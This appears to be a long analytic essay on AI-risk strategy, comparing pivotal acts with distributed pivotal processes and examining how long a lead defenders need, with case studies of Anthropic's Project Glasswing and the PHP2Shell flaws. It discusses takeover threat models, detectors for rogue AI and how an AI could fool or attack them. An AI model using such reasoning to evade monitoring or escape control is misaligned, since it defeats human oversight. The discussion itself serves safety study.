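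This system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. Critch thinks the process would be safer, because it could change the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, because the participants would not constantly alarm everyone else or have to staff a lab with people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

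Replying under the post, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant and whether it would take superhuman AGIs to rewrite all the software. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He called the operators a world dictatorship and asked whether anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had been so blunt about burning GPUs because he thought vagueness could make any proposal sound less scary.

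He has a point, because Critch says who would build the emitters but not who would decide to fire them. If one international body controls all the triggers, many institutions have together created a decisive actor that everyone has to trust. If every participant can fire at any target, there are many such actors, and the risk of misuse grows with their number. With ten operators who each have a 1% chance per year of firing wrongly, the yearly chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. Requiring two of them to agree would cut this to about 0.4% if their mistakes are independent, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

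Critch's mention of different jurisdictions suggests that each country might control the emitters on its own territory. That would avoid a world dictatorship, but it would give every country a veto over shutting down a rogue AI inside its borders. Suppose ten countries have enough computing hardware to matter, and each is independently 90% likely to join. There is a 93% chance that at least eight will join, which would be enough for most treaties. But there is only a 35% chance that all ten will, and a reckless developer can move to a country that stayed out. The members would then have to accept the gap or act across a border, and a country they attacked may not see much difference between a coalition and a single attacker.

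Using an emitter across a border could mean firing a missile into another country. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on explosive warheads, so the immune system might be a network of missiles. This raises the question of whether a system in the United States would fire a missile into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

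The same commenter worked out how to make the monitoring hard to hack. A cluster of computers would inspect internet traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a supervisor machine with no outside connection. Regular signals from each computer would show whether it had crashed, and a person would review every alert before anything fired. The system could still fail without being hacked if it didn't recognize a rogue AI. The commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behavior, and asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running a test.

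A second commenter thought that every way of building the detector had a serious flaw. An imprecise detector would shut down everyone's computers if it fired readily and miss rogue AIs if it fired reluctantly. A precise detector would have to recognize kinds of AI that its designers had never seen, unless they kept updating it, in which case a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supply the updates.

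Spreading the work across countries doesn't solve this. Countries that all bought the same detector would share its flaws. If each country built its own, an AI trying to spread everywhere would have to fool every detector, but an AI that could choose where to run would only have to find the country with the worst one.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Rob Bensinger, a researcher at MIRI, objected to Critch's claim that a distributed process is safer. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that a process can be less likely to *cause* a bad outcome without being less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing. This reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but far more harm followed because people went untested. Similarly, partners and approvals might keep a careful AI project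 from doing damage but slow it so much that a careless project destroys the world first.

The two kinds of safety can be put into one sum. Let h be the chance that a project itself causes a catastrophe, and f the chance that, if it does not, it fails to prevent somebody else's. The total risk is then

h + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose a lab acting alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't cause one, a 25% chance of failing to prevent one. The total risk is 40%. Now suppose that bringing in partners cuts the chance of causing a catastrophe to 5%, but the delays raise the chance of failing to prevent one. The partners reduce the total risk as long as that chance of failure stays below about 37%. The numbers are invented, but whether to bring in partners depends on how much delay they cause and how little time there is.

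Bensinger expects there to be very little time to act. He thinks that once some group works out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completes a pivotal act or process first. He also expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. He is fine with slowing the whole field down beforehand, if it can be done sanely and without hostility. But he thinks any unnecessary step "seems like suicide" once a careful project is building and aligning its AGI. He also worries that a plan with many actors and stages has more places to fail and makes flaws harder to spot.

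The sum leaves out Critch's main point that other projects do not move at a fixed speed. If they race harder because they hear that a lab plans to shut them down, that lab loses some of the time it saved by working without partners. Critch and Bensinger both worry that careless projects will get there first, but they disagree about which plan makes this more likely.

Bensinger did not want people to stop discussing pivotal processes, and said humanity should choose one if it turned out to be the best option. But he objected that Critch was stigmatizing pivotal acts. Someone who thinks they are probably unnecessary might still see a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If nobody has felt able to discuss the idea, the people who have to carry it out will be rushing into a plan they have barely examined. This is a good argument for open discussion, but a lab that openly discusses how it would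 shut down its rivals will frighten them, as Critch says. Researchers outside such labs can examine the idea with less risk of alarming rivals.

### Heroic acts and small changes

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, would rather drop the concept. He thinks it leads people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not what makes complex systems safe. He compares the problem to running a nuclear power plant. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor, but most of a plant's safety comes from measures at many points, with layers of defense that keep one failure from leading to another.

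The definition of a pivotal act excludes most measures of this kind. Kulveit's example is a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. If it works and each year persuades a fifth of the developers who are still careless, 11% of the original careless group will remain after ten years. That would greatly reduce the danger if it depended on how careful developers are on average. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, the remaining 11%, who may be the hardest to persuade, could still cause one.

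In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit traces the disagreement to whether people expect AI to develop in sudden jumps or through steep but continuous change. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one jump, only those present at the jump can act. If there are stages in between, as Christiano also expects, people will see AIs make clumsy attempts to deceive them, and many people will have time to act. Kulveit prefers to look for "steering forces", such as profits or professional culture, that push many developers in a good direction. He thinks developers will more likely than not pursue parts of alignment anyway, for instance because aligned systems work better, but he does not think this would be enough.

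Bensinger replied that some things change gradually and others don't, and that AGI would be a new invention that works in some places where earlier AI fails. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, and argued that if humanity needs that key, it doesn't matter that most problems have other solutions. Kulveit estimated a chance of around 2–5% that the solution would be a deliberately planned pivotal act. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will be what saves it.

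No single AI can kill everyone at present, and Kulveit suggested in a comment under *Continuity Assumptions* that humanity could instead aim to keep it that way as AI improves. That would mean never giving any AI, even one built to protect people, the power to decide whether humanity survives.

Byrnes answered that this would take many separate defenses, each ready before an uncontrolled AI could exploit the weakness it covers, including defenses against microscopic machines, engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war. He thought humanity could probably survive one missing defense, unless it was the one against microscopic machines, but perhaps not two or three. With seven defenses, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready in time, there would be a 15% chance that at least two were missing. Some would also need countries to cooperate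 against threats that are still hypothetical. To protect nuclear weapons from hacking, armed forces might have to give an AI deep access to the computers that control the weapons, and Byrnes doubted they would.

### Whom people would trust with the job

Buterin's objection to giving a small group so much power applies to governments and international bodies as well as to labs. He wrote *My techno-optimism* shortly after OpenAI's board, which was designed as a check on the profit motive, tried to fire chief executive Sam Altman. In Buterin's account, five people made a major decision based on secret information and refused to explain it until employees threatened to quit en masse.

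Buterin thinks AI makes such concentrations of power more dangerous. Rulers have always needed many people to watch their subjects and fight their wars, and those people could refuse. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees. He fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

Advocates of pivotal acts answer that the group should only end the acute risk period and then leave humanity's future to a wider, slower process. But others would have to trust the group to give up its power, and if it were strong enough to stop every other AI project, nobody could force it to.

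Buterin doubts that a balance among many AIs of similar strength would last. The people who run Ethereum have tried for years to keep any one participant from dominating, and it took deliberate, coordinated effort to reduce the leading software client, Prysm, from above 70% of the network to under 45%. The strongest of several superintelligent AIs might improve itself and pull far ahead, and Buterin thinks nothing could then restore the balance.

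In 2023, Buterin asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see one group get advanced AI ten years before anyone else or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

Buterin admitted that each poll was small but thought the uniform result made up for it. It only partly does, because people chose whether to answer, and presumably many of them followed Buterin and shared his distrust of central power. The same bias could affect all nine polls, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. The question also left out the more usual situation in which several developers compete. And a ten-year monopoly is not quite a pivotal act, because supporters of such an act could promise to give up control much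 sooner.

Still, the result counts against the hope that people would accept a multinational body where they would not accept a company. Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, along with a requirement to publish the models that remained legal, might be more popular than licensing a few developers. MIRI, too, has turned from pivotal acts toward an international halt. But a ten-year delay for everyone would also require stopping every developer who wanted to go ahead, and the polls did not cover whom people would trust to enforce it.

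## How large a lead over rivals each plan needs

The group in Buterin's polls would have had advanced AI ten years before anyone else. Real leads are much shorter. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. Whether a lead of a few months helps depends on what the leader is ahead in and how long the protection takes to put in place.

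### Three kinds of lead

A developer has a general capability lead if its AI is better than every rival's at nearly everything that matters. The pivotal act needs this kind of lead, measured against the nearest rival. If nineteen competitors are three years behind and one is three months behind, the developer's lead is three months.

Defenders can also get access to a model before attackers do. They don't have to build AI themselves, and the model doesn't have to be designed for defense. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, uses "differential access" for a program in which a developer gives only selected users access to a model.

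Finally, defenders can be ahead in one protective application and behind in everything else. A country with mediocre AI could still have a vaccine ready before anyone makes the virus it protects against. Forethought's proposal aims for this kind of lead, and most of Buterin's examples need it too.

A plan built on open, shared defenses needs a lead only in the application, as long as sharing the defense doesn't help attackers. Publishing the design of a good air filter, for example, does little to help someone who wants to release a virus. But a tool that finds flaws in software also helps attackers, because they can exploit the same flaws that defenders need to fix. Defenders who want a head start need the tool first, so somebody has to keep it from others.

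Whoever gives defenders early access to a tool must also be ahead of anyone who might release an equivalent one. Anthropic could offer defenders a head start only while no other company had released an equally good model. Early access therefore needs a lead in general capability, though a much smaller one than a pivotal act requires. A defensive program that starts out open can end up relying on one company's willingness to keep its best model private. The alternative is to fix software so quickly that defenders don't need a head start.

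### When a lead is long enough

All three kinds of lead have to meet the same condition:

lead > time to build the protection + time to deploy it.

The lead is the time between when defenders can start work and when attackers can carry out the attack. It has to be long enough to build and deploy the defense. For a vaccine, building means designing and testing it, and deploying means manufacturing it and vaccinating people. For a pivotal act, building means aligning the AI, and deploying means using it to stop the rivals. If a developer is six months ahead but needs nine months to make its AI safe and one more to act, it is four months short. It can either skip some of the safety work or let a rival catch up.

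Defenders can meet the condition by lengthening their lead, for example by keeping a model private or by slowing or stopping rivals. They can also meet it by shortening the work, for example with automatic software updates or vaccine factories that are ready before an epidemic. Defensive acceleration and Forethought's tools mostly shorten the work, which makes rivals' actions matter less.

A lead can also end early. A rival may do the same research sooner than the leader expected. A thief can skip the research by copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, everyone catches up at once. The developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

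These risks add up over a long plan. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead in research but has a 5% chance each month of having its weights stolen. It has a 74% chance of keeping its lead for six months and a 54% chance of keeping it for all twelve. A plan that needed the whole year would fail nearly half the time, even if no rival caught up through its own research.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

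Anthropic announced its hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). The company gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The program began with about 50 partners, and in early June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The defenders' exclusive head start lasted nine weeks, until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

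*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure skill at exploiting a flaw, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI distinguishes this from skill at finding flaws, which an attacker also needs.

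Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was closer to four months than seven, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also about three months ahead of the trend. In mid-May, however, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that a security version of GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to comparisons that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and to others that used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

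The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. One startup claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

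So the model's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws, which defenders need less than finding them. Keeping the model private probably did more to keep a strong attack tool from criminals than to give defenders a unique way of finding flaws. But exploitation also has a defensive use, because a working attack can show that a flaw is real and save people from investigating false alarms.

### Where the head start was long enough

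Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, met the condition. By May 22, less than seven weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Browsers usually update themselves, so suppose the fixes took another two weeks to reach most users. Building and deploying them would then have taken about eight and a half weeks, just under the nine weeks before the general release. Mozilla could do this because it writes its own software and can send fixes directly to users.

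In open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, the same model mostly produced a backlog of unfixed flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers conventionally get before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more fixes soon.

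Maintainers still had a backlog in the autumn. As of November 2, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. If all of those fixes came after the April launch, maintainers were fixing about 21 a week, and at that rate the rest of the reported flaws would take another four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports were recent and some of the flaws will turn out not to need fixing. The dashboard also counts a flaw as fixed when a patch is available, whether or not anyone has installed it.

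*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The maintainer of curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had fixed them before attackers could use them, so the low number doesn't show whether the head start worked.

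Anthropic said in October that its main bottleneck was the number of people available to check the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A longer head start would help only if people used the time to work through the backlog. Companies that fix their own code seem to work much faster. Customers using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

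### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers had to rush out fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under the right conditions let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the delay.

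A PHP developer noticed the first signs of a security problem in 2024, while fixing another issue found in an audit. Nobody knew how to exploit the problem, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept, so work stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on August 24.

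Three groups reporting the same problem within two weeks is a bad sign for any plan that relies on defenders knowing something first, because a criminal group with similar tools might have found the problem too.

The PHP team planned to publish the fix on October 22, but word leaked on October 20 and they released it the next day, 71 days after the first August report. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaw came on October 17. That gave the PHP team a lead of 67 days, which was too short even to finish building the fix, and deployment could begin only after the release. A scan cited in IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer get standard support. The PHP team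 made emergency fixes for some of these versions but none for the oldest.

The defenders had failed by the condition above, but the disaster many people expected didn't come. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, nobody had reported mass exploitation as of October 26. By then, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets.

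The main reason seems to be that attackers who know about a flaw still need to do a lot of work to build an attack that works on most websites. If the lead lasts until they have such an attack, it had not clearly ended by October 26. This was partly luck, because the security firm Trail of Bits already had an exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked on standard setups, and the firm kept it private. A criminal group with the same exploit would have had hundreds of thousands of targets.

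Site owners could also switch their sites off, a defense that takes no time to build. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations that could not install the fix to go offline. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts.

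The true number may be higher, because one version of the attack reads passwords from a server's memory and leaves almost no trace. For some targets, the lead was clearly too short. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who used the flaws to take over firewalls, got into a network affiliated with the US government and tried passwords on every account there. PHP had to fix another batch of critical flaws less than a month after the first emergency, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*, and defenders had to meet the condition again.

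### Why an uncontrolled superintelligence is a harder case

The PHP defenders' lead was too short, but they survived because their attackers were slow. Even with AI's help, people needed days or weeks to turn a published flaw into a reliable attack. A superintelligence might need only minutes, leaving defenders without that extra time. The PHP attackers also gained little from each success. A company can repeatedly restore a hacked website from a backup, but a single takeover by an uncontrolled AI could be permanent.

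Software is also one of the quickest things to repair. If a country needed five years to replace vulnerable equipment in its power grid, a seven-month lead in AI would cover about an eighth of that time. The new equipment would have to be in place, or nearly so, before the dangerous AI arrived.

A more basic problem is that the leader's own AI might be the dangerous one. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start over outsiders who did not have the model. If Mythos Preview had been an uncontrolled AI, the head start would have been zero, and the defenders would have been running the attacker on their own systems. A lead over rivals gives the leader time to deal with the rivals' AI, but it helps against the leader's own AI only if the leader uses that time to find out whether the AI is safe before relying on it.

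### How far ahead the leaders are

The size of a lead depends on whether it is measured in months or in ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

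With the four-month gap between those two models, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every eight months, and about 1.8 times as capable if it doubles every 4.7 months. Faster progress therefore gives the leader a bigger advantage in a direct contest, which a pivotal act depends on. It doesn't help defenders, because they still have only four months before the follower can do what the leader does today, and faster AI progress doesn't make website owners install updates sooner.

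It seems very unlikely that 1.8 times the ability would be enough to stop every other AI project in the world, and nobody has shown that it would be. Supporters of a pivotal act have to hope for a much larger gap, which might open if the first AI that can improve itself gets far ahead of the rest. The gap Scher and colleagues estimated between American and Chinese companies is also a matter of months.

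Followers can undermine restricted access without matching the leader, because they only have to reach the level that the leader was trying to keep private. By June 26, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate irrelevant. In his reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed that anyone could keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands. These comparisons cover only the models that outsiders know about. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before it told the public, and any other lab could also have an unannounced model.

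### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

A developer usually gets a lead by going faster, but its rivals can respond by going faster too. Critch made this argument about labs that plan to shut down their competitors, but a lab with no such plan can provoke the same response, because nobody wants to be far behind in a technology this valuable.

Suppose two developers would each build a dangerous AI in 36 months. One speeds up and will now finish in 24, and the other responds by speeding up to finish in 28. If the first developer uses its whole four-month lead for caution, the world faces dangerous AI after 28 months instead of 36. It loses eight months of general preparation and gains four months in which careful people can study a finished system before anyone uses one. If the rival had also sped up by 12 months, there would be no lead, and the world would have lost a year of preparation.

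The usual reply is that rivals are racing anyway, for money and national advantage, and that if a careful developer holds back, a careless one will take the lead. A safety-minded leader can at least use its lead to test its systems, help defenders, or bargain with rivals from a stronger position. In the example, the developer gives up eight months with weaker systems for four months with the finished one, which makes sense if a month with the finished system is worth more than two months without it. This trade should appeal less to people who, like Christiano, expect to learn a lot from weaker systems, and more to those who think the dangerous problems will appear only in the finished system.

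Project Glasswing is some evidence for the reply, since Anthropic held back a valuable product and used the time to help others fix their software. It provides little evidence about how much Anthropic's progress sped up its rivals. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, but must have been working on it long before the April announcement.

The Glasswing case also shows how much depends on the leader's own judgment. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to keep people from misusing models like Mythos Preview. It released Claude Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic may well have been close to finishing better safeguards when it made that statement, but it decided for itself when they were good enough. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly objected that Anthropic was withholding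 the details of the program's results and asking people to trust it. Rivals deciding whether to slow down have even less reason to trust a leader's caution, since they lose the most if the leader is only pretending to wait.

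## When protection must begin and how long it must last

Whether a lead is long enough depends partly on when protection must begin and how long it must last. People easily confuse these two questions, because a plan to stop dangerous AI in time can sound like a plan to stop it permanently.

Protection can arrive late if people can survive the early damage and repair it. Covid vaccines arrived roughly a year after the virus and still saved millions of lives. But protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be in place before the AI is running, if one failure is enough for a catastrophe and defenses cannot contain the AI after that point.

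No single protection has to last forever, as long as a replacement is ready when it stops working, just as manufacturers update the flu vaccine every year. But every handover can fail. If a society needs ten handovers and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. Ord's arithmetic about shrinking risks applies here too, because a series of stopgaps is safe in the long run only if the handovers become more reliable or eventually unnecessary.

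### Why a pivotal act comes after the leader's AI and before its rivals'

A pivotal act requires a powerful AI, so it cannot happen until the leader has one. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has found a way for a "passively safe" AI, one too weak to do harm whatever its goals, to stop every other AGI. The first dangerous system therefore exists before the protection does, and until the act is complete, the world depends on the leader to keep its own AI under control.

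The act also has to come before rivals can build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that five more developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could. Bensinger forecasts a catastrophe within a few years of the first AGI unless a pivotal act or process comes first. That forecast doesn't require any single project to be very reckless. Suppose the five rivals arrive at even intervals over the two years, and each then has a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe. The chance that a rival has already caused one is about 9% after one year. It rises to 38% after two years, because more projects are running, and to about 90% after five. Christiano would object that the monthly risk should fall as developers learn from weaker systems and copy each other's safety methods.

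Stopping the nearest rival isn't enough. In the same passage, Yudkowsky imagines Facebook's AI lab destroying the world after six months or, if somebody stops that lab, an open-source project doing it after a year.

Burning the world's GPUs once wouldn't stop rivals for long either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. If output keeps growing at that rate, factories will produce as much computing power in the next nine months as they have in their whole history. If somebody destroyed every AI chip but left the factories running, the world could replace its present stock in about nine months. To stop rivals for longer, Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would have to keep burning new chips.

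Arbital doesn't require the stop to be permanent. Its list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences "in the nice case, only temporarily". But Arbital defines a pivotal act by the difference it makes a billion years later. A temporary stop can meet that definition only if people use it to produce something lasting, because a stop that leaves everyone where they started only causes a delay.

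### Time pressure without competitors

Arbital describes the hope that uploaded researchers could do "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research", but Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that they might rush anyway.

He makes the scenario as favorable as he can. A group of people has been enhancing its own intelligence, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of its members as a precaution. The group builds a limited AI that uploads them all, permanently removes the threat from competing projects and keeps everyone sane. The AI also guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal the group gives it. The group can vote by simple majority to launch a "Sovereign" AI, which would reorganize the world according to the goal it is given. It can also vote to disenfranchise members, in case an enhancement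 has side effects.

The newest and most capable members then realize that their latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, the newest members could lose their votes and any influence over how the Sovereign works. There is already a popular proposal for a Sovereign in which nobody has found a serious problem. The group had planned to study it at length after uploading, but the newest members now have a reason to launch it quickly. They are probably persuasive, and they can point out that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind that hides its alien values.

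Cederborg calls this "internal time pressure". It is dangerous because the proposed goal may have a flaw that the group would have found with more time. Being good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal doesn't make someone good at finding flaws in the goal. He compares the two skills to putting a man on the Moon and predicting how a Moon program would affect society.

He also gives an example of a flaw that went unnoticed for years in a fairly prominent proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal is for an AI that would do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for longer. In one version, based on a parliament, people who value hurting others for its own sake get a lot of extra influence.

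Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. In Cederborg's second case, the public controls the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign by a two-thirds vote in a referendum. One side has enough votes but is slowly losing support. If it has 70% and loses half a percentage point a year, it will fall below two-thirds in less than seven years, however much time the AI has provided. Politicians already rush to act before they lose power. After losing the election of 1800, the US Federalists created new federal judgeships and filled them before Thomas Jefferson took office.

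Cederborg admits that every detail he adds makes his scenario less likely. The limited AI's builders could also design it to refuse to launch a Sovereign for the first fifty years, whatever the vote. The newest members could still lose their votes, but they would gain nothing by hurrying. But a few people would be making a decision that nobody could reverse for fifty years, which is close to what critics of pivotal acts fear.

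The post also started a dispute about the term "pivotal act". Its original title said that a "pivotal act AI" might not buy much time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an act must buy ample time to count as pivotal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, disagreed, since Arbital counts uploading the researchers as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail. Cederborg answered that people routinely use the term for removing the pressure that competing projects create, and that he knew of no other established name for this, but he changed the title. Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) had already suggested that such confusion arises because most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

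Randall is right about the official definition of a pivotal act, but stopping rivals may not improve humanity's chances enough to meet it if the winners then rush. Nobody can be sure beforehand that stopping rivals will be pivotal, because that depends on how people use the extra time.

### Getting the protection there first

Forethought wants protective capabilities to arrive before the dangers they address. For example, screening systems should be able to stop people from ordering the ingredients of a new pandemic virus before AI makes it easy to design one. It accepts that the market will eventually supply most valuable applications and doesn't expect anyone to bring one forward by decades. The gain might be only weeks or months for an obviously profitable application, but it could be many months or even years for one that has little commercial appeal or is hard to imagine in advance.

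Bringing protection forward slightly matters most when the protection and the danger are likely to arrive at about the same time. Suppose the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it. It then has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and bringing it forward by six months raises that to 62.5%. If the range is only six months either way, the same change raises the chance from 50% to 100%. Six months makes no difference if the protection would otherwise arrive five years late.

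*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and only Anthropic and its partners could run it. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, released in June 2026, that anyone can download. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. So in less than seven months, this level of hacking skill had become available without safeguards that a developer can enforce.

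A hypothetical tool could use Opus 4.5 to find and repair the weaknesses in hospital networks that a model of this strength could exploit. If hospitals needed ten months to build, approve and install it, it would be ready in September 2026, three months after GLM-5.2. If preparing the test data and obtaining the approvals beforehand had saved six months, it would have been ready in March, three months before GLM-5.2.

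Delaying GLM-5.2 by six months would also have put the hospitals ahead of it, but only with the cooperation of its developer, Z.ai, or the Chinese government. The hospitals could have saved the six months without asking either. This is the main attraction of Forethought's approach, but work on protective tools can also speed up AI in general. If that work had brought the open model forward by two months, the hospitals would still have been a month ahead, but at four months they would have been a month late.

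Starting protection a few months late may not matter much for hacking. Epoch AI found that US adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June, when Claude Fable 5 launched, though a survey of individuals would miss many attacks on companies.

Protective tools don't have to last long to be useful. Forethought points out that improving a current model's performance on a task can be worthwhile even if the next generation makes the improvement obsolete, because it could help during a critical period or speed up later work.

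### From a supercomputer to a laptop

Buterin's defensive program has a harder deadline to meet because much of it is slow work, such as improving ventilation in buildings and securing the world's computers. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers, who argued that his plan would be fine if strong AI were half a century away. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they said, people also have to slow down the dangerous work.

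His answer includes legal liability and, if that isn't enough, the capability to pause most AI hardware for a year or two. He describes both as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He thinks restraint can work for a while, and cites the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far. But he expects that, in a world that is not totalitarian, those who find deniable ways to cheat will eventually get ahead.

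Five years may be too long an estimate for running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks has fallen about five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, something that costs $1 million to run today would cost between $10 and $320 in five years. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. In AISI's comparison, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

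But a laptop can run a dangerous model only after somebody has trained it and its weights have become available. If a ban prevents anyone from training the model, there are no weights to download. How long the ban works depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper.

Suppose inspectors limit every project to a thousandth of the compute now needed to train a dangerous system. If the amount needed falls tenfold each year, the limit stops working after three years; if it falls fivefold, after a little over four. The cost of running AI systems has fallen at these rates, but training costs may fall more slowly, especially if the ban also restricts research. If the amount needed only halves each year, the limit lasts ten years.

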